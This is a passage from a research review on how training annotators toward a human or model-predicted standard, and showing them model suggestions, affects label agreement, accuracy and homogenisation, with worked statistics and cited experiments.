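Suppose the items contribute 1 unit of variance and the other three sources contribute 0.5 each. The intraclass correlation is then 0.4. Training that makes every annotator perfectly careful removes $\sigma_e^2$ and raises the correlation to 0.5. Training that leaves annotators as careless as before but eliminates their personal reactions removes $\sigma_c^2$ and also raises the correlation to 0.5. The first would be an improvement and the second could well be homogenisation, so the individual variances matter more than the ratio.

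Only repeat labels can separate $\sigma_c^2$ from $\sigma_e^2$. If annotators rate the same items twice, half the average squared difference between each annotator's two ratings of an item estimates $\sigma_e^2$. This assumes that annotators have forgotten their first answers and haven't changed their minds.

With yes-or-no labels, the simplest version of this is self-agreement, the rate at which people repeat their own label. The same rise in "harmful" labels, from 60% to 90%, can raise or lower self-agreement. Suppose first that everyone in the pool leans toward "harmful" but wavers, choosing it 60% of the time. Each person then repeats their own label only 52% of the time. If training raises that 60% to 90%, self-agreement rises to 82%, and training has only reduced the wavering.

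The annotators in another pool might have settled views but slip on 10% of labels, which gives a self-agreement of 82%. If 60% of their labels are "harmful" before training, 62.5% of them must believe "harmful" is correct, because 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. If 90% of the labels are "harmful" after training and self-agreement is still 82%, all of them now believe it, including the 37.5% who previously disagreed. The remaining "harmless" labels are slips.

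Real annotators mostly fall between these two pools. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) compared self-agreement with agreement between annotators in 17 sets of labelled posts, and self-agreement was higher in all but one. Much of the disagreement in these sets therefore came from stable differences between people, though repeat labels alone can't show whether those differences were legitimate views or persistent misunderstandings.

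Labels can also converge on some items while annotators' standards differ as much as before. Suppose ten annotators each have a personal cut-off for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. An answer with a severity of 60 exceeds six of the cut-offs, so six annotators call it harmful. If training lowers everyone's cut-off by 30 points, nine call it harmful, but the distances between their cut-offs haven't changed. The disagreement has moved to milder answers. Six annotators now call an answer with a severity of 30 harmful, up from three. A fair test of convergence therefore needs items from the whole range of severity.

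### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Firms ask several people about each item so that one person's mistake won't decide the label. This works less well if they tend to make the same mistakes. Let $r$ be the average correlation between two annotators' errors across items. If each annotator's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average error of $n$ annotators is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

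Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, the variance for $n_{\text{eff}}$ fully independent annotators, gives the effective number of annotators:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten annotators count as ten independent ones if the correlation $r$ is zero, as 5.3 if $r$ is 0.1, and as only 1.8 if $r$ is 0.5. Hiring more people soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is two when $r$ is 0.5.

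Most of the recent measurements of $r$ come from panels of language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. For the model whose repeated ratings were most correlated in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings were equivalent to 1.116 independent ratings and twenty were equivalent to 1.123.

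These figures give a reason to worry about people who all learn from one model, but they are not estimates of how correlated those people's errors would be. Human annotators share errors even without training, because some items are hard for everybody. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. Kohli simulated the labels by drawing them at random from each item's human distribution, so the correlation came entirely from differences between items, not from annotators influencing each other. An effective number of five out of ten is therefore not in itself a sign of conformity. The useful comparison is with the same pool before training, or with an untrained pool on the same items.

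The effective number also misses errors that are equally common on every item. In the 60-to-90% example, annotators label independently and all items have the same split, so $r$ is zero and ten annotators count as ten both before and after training. If the answers were in fact harmless, training would have raised the error rate from 60% to 90%, and the majority would be wrong on nearly every item. The effective number would not change, because it reflects noise and not bias.

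A higher effective number of judges does not guarantee a better majority vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels of models on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Three leading models from different companies counted as 1.41 independent judges, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven counted as 3.83 but was right 91.5% of the time, because its weaker members made more mistakes. They also found that the average correlation between judges can fall while majority decisions get worse, if a smaller group within the panel makes the same errors.

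The answer also depends on whether the panel has to find one correct label or reproduce the range of human opinion. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on three datasets with many human labels per item. The 32 models counted as about two votes when judged by their errors against a single correct label, and were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly drawn human labels when judged by how closely their combined labels matched the human distribution. The second comparison is more relevant to a study of homogenisation, because an annotator who departs from the majority isn't necessarily making an error.

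### Agreement with the model and agreement among annotators

Annotators' agreement with one another can fall while their agreement with the model rises, or the reverse, so it needs to be measured separately from the match rate that a firm training people toward a model's answers will naturally track. In the worked example, suppose the model answers "harmful" for every item. Agreement with the model rises from 60% to 90%, and pairwise agreement rises from 0.52 to 0.82. If the model had answered "harmless" instead, the same change in labels would have cut agreement with the model from 40% to 10%, with the same rise in pairwise agreement. If training raised the share who match the model from 30% to 70%, pairwise agreement would be 0.58 before and after.

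A strict enough requirement to match the model forces annotators to label alike on the items it covers. If two annotators each match the model on 95% of items, they can disagree with each other on at most 10% of them. But agreement between annotators doesn't imply agreement with the model, since they can agree perfectly with one another and reject the model's answer every time.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind without any training. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items. Each group's average scores were highly reliable, but the two groups' averages agreed less well with each other, and the level of agreement depended on the grading scale.

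*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) offers two simple, separate measures. The first is the share of items with a ghost prediction, meaning a label from the model that no human annotator gave. The second is how often an annotator departs from the human majority, which ranged from 26% to 47% across four datasets of online comments. Ghost predictions become rarer as more people label each item, so comparisons need panels of equal size. In a before-and-after study, ghost predictions could show whether training has introduced a new answer, good or bad. It has if no untrained annotator gave the model's label and many trained ones do.

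Neither kind of agreement is the same as accuracy, though they can go together. Wind (2012), in *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings in Writing Assessment*, compared the scores that 20 raters gave to 365 school essays with those of an expert committee, and found that indices of agreement among the raters gave much the same information as direct measures of accuracy. This is some reassurance that agreement can indicate accuracy when raters' mistakes are mostly independent. It would not carry over to annotators who had learned the same mistakes from one answer key, because their agreement could rise as their accuracy fell.

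Agreement also depends on when it is measured. In *Gold vs. Translation*, a GPT-5.2 system reviewed the human labels and flagged possible problems for annotators to reconsider. The paper reports agreement on the labels from before that review, so the review couldn't raise the model's agreement with people. A firm that measures only the corrected labels can't tell how much of the agreement came from its own review process.

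### A study that could separate learning from conformity

A before-and-after comparison at one firm would not show why annotators converged. They may improve with practice, any feedback may make them more consistent, and people who dislike the standard may quit. A better study would randomly assign annotators to three groups. The first would train toward a model-predicted standard and the second toward a human standard, with the same number of practice items and the same form of feedback. The third would label the practice items without feedback. Changes in the third group would show the effect of practice alone, and the difference between the first two would show what the model's answers add to ordinary training.

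The two standards have to disagree on some of the practice items, or the first two groups will receive identical training. Neither group should learn who or what wrote its standard, because people may treat an answer differently if they know it came from a machine. Pay and time limits should also be equal across groups. James warns that tight deadlines push people toward superficial judgments, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. The researchers should try to collect final labels from everyone they assigned, including people who did badly in training, so that they don't mistake the loss of dissenters for a change of mind.

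All annotators would label new items unaided before and after training, at a flat rate of pay. The researchers could split the items at random into two sets and give half of the annotators the first set before training and the second afterwards, with the order reversed for the others. A difference in difficulty between the sets then can't be mistaken for an effect of training.

The most informative items would be those on which the model is known to be wrong. Someone has to establish the right answer independently, from a checkable fact or from experts who haven't seen the model's answer. The model's mistakes also have to follow a pattern that annotators could have learned in training, because they can't see its answers to new items. A model that takes sarcasm literally would be suitable. Annotators would train on its labels, which would mark some sarcastic posts as hateful, and then be tested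 on new sarcastic posts shown with the threads that make their meaning clear.

| Fresh items | If annotators only learned | If they conformed |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | More correct labels | More correct labels |
| Model wrong | No shift toward its answer | Shift toward its answer |
| No single right answer | Most of the split remains | The split shrinks toward the model's answer |

The first row can't tell learning from conformity, which is why a rise in accuracy on ordinary items settles so little. On the items where the model is wrong, let $m$ be the share of labels that match its answer. The effect of the model-predicted standard, with the effect of practice removed, is

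$$(m_{\text{after}}-m_{\text{before}})_{\text{model standard}}-(m_{\text{after}}-m_{\text{before}})_{\text{no standard}}$$

Suppose 30% of annotators in both groups misread the sarcastic posts before training. After training, 55% misread them in the group with the model-predicted standard and 28% in the group with no standard. The effect is then 25 − (−2) = 27 percentage points. If the rate fell to 15% in the group with the human standard, training itself would have helped, and the model's answers would have caused the harm. The researchers should treat annotators, rather than labels, as the units in this comparison, because even ten thousand labels from three annotators give a sample of only three.

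A shift toward the wrong answer could mean that annotators now sincerely read sarcasm as hatred, or that they have learned what the firm wants and supply it. For some of the posts, the researchers could ask annotators both what they think and which label the training standard would give. Annotators who can predict the standard's label but choose a different one themselves have learned the standard without adopting it. The researchers could also pay a bonus for matching the standard on another set of items. If annotators move toward the model's labels only when the bonus applies, they are complying and have kept their own judgment.

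Measuring convergence on the contested items requires a comparison between groups. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) sets out a version of kappa in which each pair consists of one annotator from each of two pools. It also distinguishes agreement between pools from agreement within a pool and from a person's agreement with themselves. *GRASP* (2023) applies this version of kappa to groups of annotators within a dataset. In the running example, two trained annotators agree 82% of the time, but a trained and an untrained one agree only 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). The trained group has become more uniform and has also moved away from how people label without training. Giving the remaining dissenters in every group the rule, the context and the facts, and asking them again, would show how many of the lost differences were errors.

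Finally, each annotator would label some items twice before training and some twice after it, several weeks apart each time. She would also label a few of the same items both before and after training. If she changes 18% of her labels with no training in between, a 20% change across training is probably just her ordinary inconsistency. A 40% change, mostly toward the model's answers, would be much harder to explain that way. Without the repeats, a study could mistake an annotator who had become more careful for one who had given up her own view.

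## What training raters to a human standard does to their judgments

Employers and examination boards were training raters, the people who score employees or essays, to match one set of answers from human experts long before anyone labelled data for chatbots. Their research can show how readily people adopt a standard, but not what happens when a model has written it.

Early courses warned raters about common mistakes such as the halo effect, in which a single strong or weak quality colours the scores for everything else. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, found that training reduced halo but did not make ratings more accurate. This can happen because a rater who has just been warned about halo may vary the scores of an employee who deserves high scores on everything. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness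 in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, report that reducing such biases can even lower accuracy.

### How frame-of-reference training works

In 1981 the psychologists Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training, which gives raters a shared idea of what good and bad performance look like. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical session of about 45 minutes. The trainees will rate managers from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, including leadership and interpersonal sensitivity. The trainer reads out the definition of each dimension and the descriptions attached to points on the scale, then discusses behaviour that would earn high or low scores. For example, a manager shows leadership by stating the purpose of a meeting and asking for the employee's views.

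The trainees then watch a practice video of a manager who does well on some dimensions and badly on others. They rate the manager, put their ratings on a whiteboard and discuss them. Finally, the trainer gives the target score for each dimension and explains why the manager deserves it. *Teaching raters to see* (2026), an article on assessment in health professions education, still describes a similar sequence of examples, practice ratings, feedback and discussion of the reasoning.

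Researchers test the trainees on new videos by comparing their ratings with experts' ratings, which the field calls "true scores". In the studies that Gorman and colleagues analysed, the experts were three graduate students with an average of three years' experience in assessing managers. They rated each video independently, then met to agree on the true scores. They gave one manager 2.7 for leadership, so a trainee who gives that manager 3.5 has an error of 0.8.

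The training seems to affect how raters think about performance as well as the ratings they give. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* (Gorman and Rentsch, 2009) compared raters' schemas (their mental pictures of what performance consists of) with a reference schema. Trained raters' schemas were closer to the reference than a control group's, and raters with closer schemas gave more accurate ratings.

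### What "more accurate" means in the meta-analyses

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support the method. They express its effect as

$$d=\frac{\text{mean accuracy of trained raters}-\text{mean accuracy of untrained raters}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy}}$$

According to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) put the effect of training on raters' accuracy at $d$ = 0.83, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) put it at $d$ = 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters on the older estimate and 69% on the newer one. The newer estimate deserves more weight because it draws on over four times as many studies. Roch and colleagues suggest that the two differ because of the number and size of the samples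 and how researchers measured accuracy.

Accuracy in these studies means closeness to the experts' scores, and different measures of closeness can give different results. Roch and colleagues found the largest improvements in accuracy about behaviour and in a measure called Borman's differential accuracy, which uses correlations to compare how a rater and the experts order people on each dimension. Because this measure ignores constant harshness, a rater who marks everyone a point lower than the experts can still do very well on it, just as Anna's and Ben's scores correlated perfectly although they never agreed.

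McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, argue that weak control groups inflated earlier results. They used a stricter control group and tested the parts of the training separately. Instruction in the human standard made raters agree more with one another, but their ratings were no closer to the true scores than the control group's. Repeated practice ratings raised accuracy, and feedback on those ratings raised it further.

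Practice also affected the results of experiments by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, who trained 85 students and 42 employees in different ways and tested them before the course, straight afterwards and a month later. Participants got better at recalling what had happened in a short film each time they took the test, whichever training they had received. In a before-and-after study without a control group, that improvement would have looked like an effect of the course.

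### Which differences between raters shrank

Gorman and colleagues pooled four earlier studies that had randomly assigned 471 American undergraduates to frame-of-reference training or a control session. The control session covered the same definitions and included a general video on assessing performance. Everyone then watched two executives, one weaker and one stronger, in a staged meeting with a subordinate, and rated both on the five dimensions and overall. Gorman and colleagues split the variation in the ratings into its sources.

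| Source of variation | Trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the weaker and stronger executive | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Individual raters' reactions to each executive | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Residual | 25.9% | 39.3% |

Training mainly changed how people rated the weaker executive. Trained raters gave him lower scores than the control group did on five of the six ratings, while the two groups rated the stronger executive about equally. The university where people trained made almost no difference, and neither did general harshness, which accounted for 1.7% of the variation among trained raters.

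Gorman and colleagues conclude that a shared standard suppresses raters' idiosyncrasies. Their percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they are shares of the total variation. If training had widened the gap between the two executives' average scores by 60% and left every rater's quirks unchanged, the gap would account for about 56% of the variation, and the combined share for individual reactions and residual variation would fall from 62% to about 41%. These figures are close to the trained group's. The spread of scores on each dimension was also only marginally smaller after training. Much of the change may therefore have come from raters distinguishing better between the two executives rather than becoming more alike.

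Each person rated each video once, so the study can't separate a rater's settled view of an executive from a careless rating. With only two videos, it also can't rule out that raters were responding to something else about the two people, such as age or looks. Gorman and colleagues also acknowledge that the control group never practised on a video.

If trained raters all made the same errors, adding more of them to a panel would bring little benefit. Wirz, Melchers and colleagues tested something close to this by drawing assessor teams of different sizes from 383 people's ratings in a simulated selection exercise. Training affected accuracy more than team size or the assessors' background did, but larger teams were also more accurate in most conditions. This suggests that assessors trained to a human standard still make errors that are at least partly independent.

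### How much harshness survives in essay scoring

Essay scoring is closer to annotation, since raters score many texts against a written guide. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, randomly assigned 66 raters for a statewide writing test in Georgia to two forms of training. Some discussed practice essays in a group led by an expert, while others worked alone at their own pace and conferred one-on-one with a trainer. All then scored the same 50 essays, and more than 99% of their scores were within one point of the experts'. The two forms were equally effective, although Raczynski had expected the group discussions to work better. Annotators usually train alone at a computer, and this study suggests they can still learn a standard that way.

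If a score counts as accurate whenever it is within one point of the experts' score, a harsh rater who always marks one point low will look excellent, and two raters who both meet this standard can still differ by two points. Raczynski therefore counted a score as accurate only if it matched the experts' score exactly.

His review of the field finds that trained raters still vary in severity and accuracy, so a student's score can depend on who marks the essay. Among the 15 trained raters whom Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish studied, some were consistently lenient and others mostly severe. *Using FACETS to Model Rater Training Effects*, Sara Weigle's 1998 study of an English placement test, compared raters before and after training. Most became more consistent in their own scoring, but significant differences in severity between raters remained. This is roughly the right result if the aim is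 to remove carelessness and keep individual standards, but examination boards usually want to remove both.

Certification limits how far a rater's scores can differ from the key on the test essays. Showing that certification changes how people read is harder, because those who fail are missing from the scoring data. The certified group would agree more than all the applicants did even if no one had learned anything.

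### Annotators who learned from experts' answers

Researchers have also used expert answers to train annotators for machine learning. In *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction* (2016), Angli Liu and colleagues proposed gated instruction, a method for training crowd workers to identify relationships in text, such as which person was born in which city. Workers complete an interactive tutorial, get immediate correction when they make a mistake, and must pass a screening before the real work. Because the method both trains workers and removes the weaker ones, better labels don't show how much anyone's judgment changed.

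In an experiment at Google, Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020) trained ten eye-care professionals to label photographs of the retina, which they describe in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*. Three retina specialists had first labelled 499 photographs independently and disagreed on 170. The specialists discussed those 170 in writing until they reached a consensus or had completed 15 rounds of review. The researchers then paired cases in which the specialists had disagreed for the same reason, and put one of each pair in a training set and the other in a test set. Each set had 36 photographs.

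After labelling the training set, participants reviewed each case where their label differed from the specialists' final answer. One group saw only the two sets of labels side by side, while the other could also read the specialists' discussion. The group with the discussions strongly agreed that they understood the reasoning in 49.1% of the cases they reviewed, compared with 17.5% for the other group. They planned to change how they labelled in 55.3% of cases, compared with 40.8%. But they were not significantly more likely to agree with the answer key.

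Participants who had read the discussions became 10.6 percentage points more accurate at recognising a blocked retinal artery in the test photographs, compared with 1.7 points for the others. The study had only ten participants and found no difference between the groups for the other three conditions, so it is modest evidence that explanations improve labels.

Participants' comments show how one course can both correct mistakes and change personal standards. Some participants had mistakenly overlooked laser scars or a small abnormality and resolved to look more carefully. Others had seen the same signs as the specialists but used a different cut-off for disease, and one planned to be more conservative about diagnosing damage from high blood pressure. Schaekermann and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors ranked cases by severity in much the same order but used different cut-offs.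 A screening programme has good reason to want a single cut-off, because the cut-off determines which patients see a specialist, but a doctor who adopts it has not necessarily corrected a mistake.

Participants who read the discussions also became less confident and found similar cases harder, the opposite of what Schaekermann and colleagues had predicted. One explanation they offer is that the discussions showed how contentious the cases were, which an answer key alone does not. The specialists' disagreement was therefore useful to learners even after the specialists had settled on one answer.

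### Whether enforced agreement damages validity

Testing specialists distinguish reliability, the consistency of scores, from validity, how well the scores reflect what the test is supposed to measure. In *The Validity of Using Holistic Scoring to Evaluate Writing* (1984), the writing researcher Davida Charney questioned whether agreement among essay raters showed that they were judging writing well. Raters who have to score quickly and agree with each other might settle on easily seen features, such as handwriting, length and spelling.

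The standard reply is that validity needs reliability. In classical test theory, if $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of a set of scores and $r_{xq}$ is their correlation with the true quality of the essays, then

$$r_{xq}\le\sqrt{r_{xx}}$$

With a reliability of 0.49, the scores can't correlate with quality above 0.7. Higher reliability raises this limit but doesn't ensure that the scores get closer to it. Suppose training teaches all the raters to reward length, which correlates 0.4 with quality. They could then agree perfectly while their scores correlated only 0.4 with quality, which may be lower than before training. Raczynski agrees that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

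In McCusker and Hauenstein's experiment, the instructional content raised agreement but didn't change accuracy, which supports only the weaker part of Charney's argument. An ordinary comparison with experts wouldn't detect the problem Charney had in mind if the experts also rewarded length.

Pamela Moss argued in *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* (1994) that agreement between independent readers is only one way to justify a judgment. A hiring committee, for instance, can read all of a candidate's work, bring different knowledge to it and argue until the members reach a decision they can defend. Disagreement then is a reason to look at the evidence again, and training the members to agree beforehand would defeat the purpose of the committee.

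Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) argue in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* that when different kinds of raters disagree about an employee, the differences are part of what workplace ratings should measure, not bias. For example, a manager and a colleague may both be right if the employee prepares well for meetings with the manager and is unhelpful the rest of the time. Training both raters to give the manager's answer would remove information about the employee.

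Defenders of standardised scoring can answer that a student's score, like a prison sentence, shouldn't depend on who happens to give it. Discussion can also pull people toward whoever has the most authority, as Sibony warned. As with sentencing, these replies are stronger for examinations than for annotation projects that can keep several labels per item. Lance and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to such projects when annotators know different things about the item, as with the slur that some gay men use affectionately.

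A project can partly ease the dispute by keeping the experts' original scores as well as the score they agree on. Raczynski did this for his essays so that he could see how much the experts had differed on each one. Trainers could then teach the clear cases as settled and use the contested ones to show what the experts disagree about.

### What changes when a model supplies the standard

The target scores in a frame-of-reference session do not have to be right. A trainer could reveal and explain a mistaken score in the same way, and a trainee who moved toward it would count as more accurate. People could therefore probably learn a model's standard too, particularly through practice with feedback, which was the effective part of the training in McCusker and Hauenstein's experiment.

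The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. A panel of experts can usually give reasons that a trainee recognises, and the eye-care professionals who saw the answers without the reasons were less inclined to change how they labelled. Annotators might similarly resist a model whose answers seemed arbitrary. But the undergraduates in Gorman and colleagues' data took part in a single session for course credit, whereas annotators may be held to the same standard every working day, with their pay or job depending on it. That could shift their labels more than a 45-minute course did.

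A model-predicted standard also lacks some of the protection that a panel provides. Experts who first judge alone can catch one another's mistakes, and their disagreements show which items are contested. Ten answers from one model are a poor substitute because they can provide little more information than one independent rating. A model's forecast of a split vote can also show that an item is contested, provided the firm keeps the forecast.

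A mistake in a model's standard could also spread further than one in a human standard. Three experts with an odd view of leadership affect the people they train, but another employer's panel will probably have different oddities. If many firms took their standard from the same model, annotators who had never worked together could learn the same mistake, and comparing labels across firms would no longer expose it.

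## What happens when annotators see the model's answer while they label

In frame-of-reference training, people rate a video first and learn the target score afterwards. Many annotation tools reverse this order, so the model's answer is already on the screen when the annotator starts reading, as in Meta's trial with comments on social media posts. This is usually called pre-annotation. It is the most direct way for a model to influence labels, but it differs from training people toward a model's standard, because an annotator may accept a suggestion on one post and then judge the next post, which has no suggestion, exactly as before. Experiments with pre-annotation therefore show how strongly a suggestion affects the label on the current item, but not whether the effect lasts once the suggestions stop.

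### How one suggestion links annotators' errors

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first answer one sees. In the classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 65 gave estimates 20 percentage points higher than those who saw 10, according to *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), which looks for the same effect in language models. Unlike the wheel's number, a model's suggestion usually carries information about the right answer, so relying on it is more reasonable and harder to resist.

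Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, also describe automation bias, which is over-reliance on advice because it comes from a machine, and its opposite, algorithm aversion. People often trust an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still does better than humans. Suggestions can therefore move annotators toward the model's answer or away from it.

When everyone on a panel sees the same suggestion, their mistakes tend to fall on the same items. Suppose each of five annotators mislabels 20% of yes-or-no items at random when working unaided. They now see suggestions from a model that is also wrong on 20% of items. Each annotator accepts the suggestion without thinking with probability $s=0.6$, and otherwise judges the item as before. The chance of an error on item $i$ is

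$$e_i=s\,m_i+(1-s)\times 0.2$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the suggestion is wrong and 0 if it is right. That makes 68% on items with a wrong suggestion and 8% on the others.

| | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per annotator | 20% | 20% |
| Pairwise agreement | 68% | 80% |
| Errors in the majority label | 5.8% | 16.6% |
| Effective number of annotators | 5 | 2.0 |

The annotators are individually as accurate as before and agree more often, but their majority label is wrong almost three times as often. With a more accurate model, whose suggestions were wrong on 5% of items, each annotator's error rate would fall from 20% to 11%, but the majority label's error rate would fall only from 5.8% to 4.5%.

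Beck and colleagues cite an earlier study in which errors followed more of a pattern after pre-annotation than when people worked alone. They also warn that studies reporting good quality from pre-annotation often measured agreement between annotators, which can overstate quality when all of them saw the same suggestions.

### Suggested themes for conversations about vaccines

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured how much a model's suggestions influenced annotators. They took 200 quotes from small-group conversations in each of two cities. In New York in 2022, residents discussed vaccines and the help available to their communities during COVID-19, and community workers drew up a list of 20 themes, such as family and friends as a reason to get vaccinated. In Boston, people discussed subjects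 such as housing and street violence before the 2021 mayoral election, and the list had 41 themes. Five annotators from Prolific marked the themes in each quote. In all, 410 people produced more than 7,000 annotations.

The control groups saw only the quotes. For the New York quotes, the researchers tried three ways of showing themes that GPT-4 had picked. One group saw them in a list under the quote, another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a third saw the themes already highlighted on the form. The researchers then repeated the plain list with themes from Llama 3.1 70B on the New York quotes and from GPT-4 on the Boston quotes.

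Their main measure was overlap, the share of the model's themes that the human panel also chose. They calculated it for panels that needed three, four or all five annotators to agree on a theme. These are the results for New York:

| Annotators who had to agree | Overlap with GPT-4, unaided | Overlap with GPT-4, after its suggestions | Overlap with Llama, after its suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
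| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

By majority vote, annotators without suggestions rejected most of GPT-4's themes, while those who saw the themes accepted more than 80% of them. The format mattered most when all five annotators had to agree, when overlap was 38% for highlighted themes, compared with 8% without suggestions. Telling annotators that the list came from AI made little difference to the overlap or to how helpful they rated the suggestions.

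Annotators took longer on the New York quotes when they saw GPT-4's suggested themes, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them, though some of the extra time may have gone on a question about how useful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on hidden questions that checked their understanding. Their confidence is therefore poor evidence that their labels had improved.

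Overlap could rise for two reasons. Looking for 20 themes in a paragraph is demanding, and a list may remind annotators of themes they would have missed. Annotators may also defer to a reading they wouldn't have reached themselves. The theme "Basing decisions on data" appeared in four quotes when annotators worked alone and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's list, which moved it from the rarest personal motive for vaccination to a tie for second most common. A health department using the assisted labels might therefore run a campaign built on statistics. That would be sensible if the unaided annotators had missed 15 mentions, but wasteful if GPT-4 had read too much into the quotes.

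The experiment can't show which of these happened, because it had no independent answer for each quote. Comparing the results with community workers' labels for quotes from the New York conversations would help, as would asking the unaided annotators to reconsider the themes they had left out. Some of the pattern suggests deference. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have interpreted "Health Education & Support" differently from the unaided crowd, because the two rarely applied it to the same quotes. With suggestions, the crowd's use of the theme moved close to GPT-4's.

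### Why GPT-4 seemed to improve

Developers often score a model by comparing its labels with those of people. Schroeder and colleagues used F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's marks that were right) with recall $R$ (the share of the right marks that it found):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose unaided annotators find a theme in 20 quotes, while the model marks 30 quotes, including 15 of those 20. The model's precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.6. If annotators who have seen the model's suggestions mark 28 quotes, 26 of them among the model's 30, its F1 rises to 0.90 even though its answers are the same.

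The real scores moved in the same way. Averaged over the 20 New York themes, GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its own suggestions had influenced the labels. The increase varied by theme. GPT-4 went from 0.28 to 0.82 on trust and relationships with community organisations, but only from 0.45 to 0.55 on unmet community needs, where annotators continued to differ from it. On discussion of the future after the pandemic, it scored 0.81 against both sets of labels.

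The 0.79 score could be more accurate if the suggestions helped annotators notice things they would have missed, but showing this would require independent evidence that GPT-4's reading was better than the crowd's. Without that evidence, the higher score shows that the labels moved toward the model's answers, and a firm using them to evaluate GPT-4 would be testing it partly against itself.

Schroeder and colleagues say that crowd workers may be especially open to influence from suggestions, and that they chose a deliberately ambiguous task. Experts, or people from the communities in the recordings, might reject more suggestions. They also note that a different pay scheme might change how quickly annotators approve suggestions. Meta's trial supports some of this caution, though its professional annotators made so few mistakes unaided that suggestions could do little to help or harm. Large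 shifts are more likely on tasks where people already disagree a lot, and some of that disagreement is legitimate.

### When the answer can be checked

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a task with a clearer right answer. Workers from Prolific checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, with or without help from an AI assistant. The assistant searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It repeated this many times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that reached the same verdict. Across all 1,918 sentences, its verdicts matched those of high-quality human raters 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers.

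Jain and colleagues focused mainly on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority of unaided workers was right 71.3% of the time. They then showed different parts of the AI's output to separate groups, averaging about 72 people each. Accuracy rose significantly only in the group that saw the search results and quotes without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Individual ratings in that group were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided workers.

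Most of the other forms of help raised accuracy only when the AI was right, and two (search results alone, and a pair of opposing AI arguments) made no significant difference even then. On the sentences the AI got right, accuracy rose from 71.3% without help to 86% with the evidence, reasoning and verdict. If the sentences were all equally difficult, agreement between two workers would rise from 59% to 76%. This convergence would come from greater accuracy, so it should not count as homogenisation. When the AI was wrong, the same help made people significantly less accurate than they were alone. Quotes without a verdict raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong.

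An AI verdict shown without reasons or a confidence level is the closest match to a label pre-filled by a model. Wrong verdicts shown this way did not significantly reduce accuracy, although groups of this size could have missed a modest effect. Accuracy clearly fell when the AI added either one to a wrong verdict. A firm that explains a model's answers to make them more persuasive could therefore make the wrong answers more persuasive too.

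The results changed as the workers gained experience. In a later round, unaided workers from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, though weaker workers dropping out could explain part of the gain. On the 280 difficult sentences, help that included the AI's verdicts and confidence now reduced the overall odds of a correct rating by about 27% (p = 0.004), which would take someone from 75% right to about 69%. Evidence alone no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.647).

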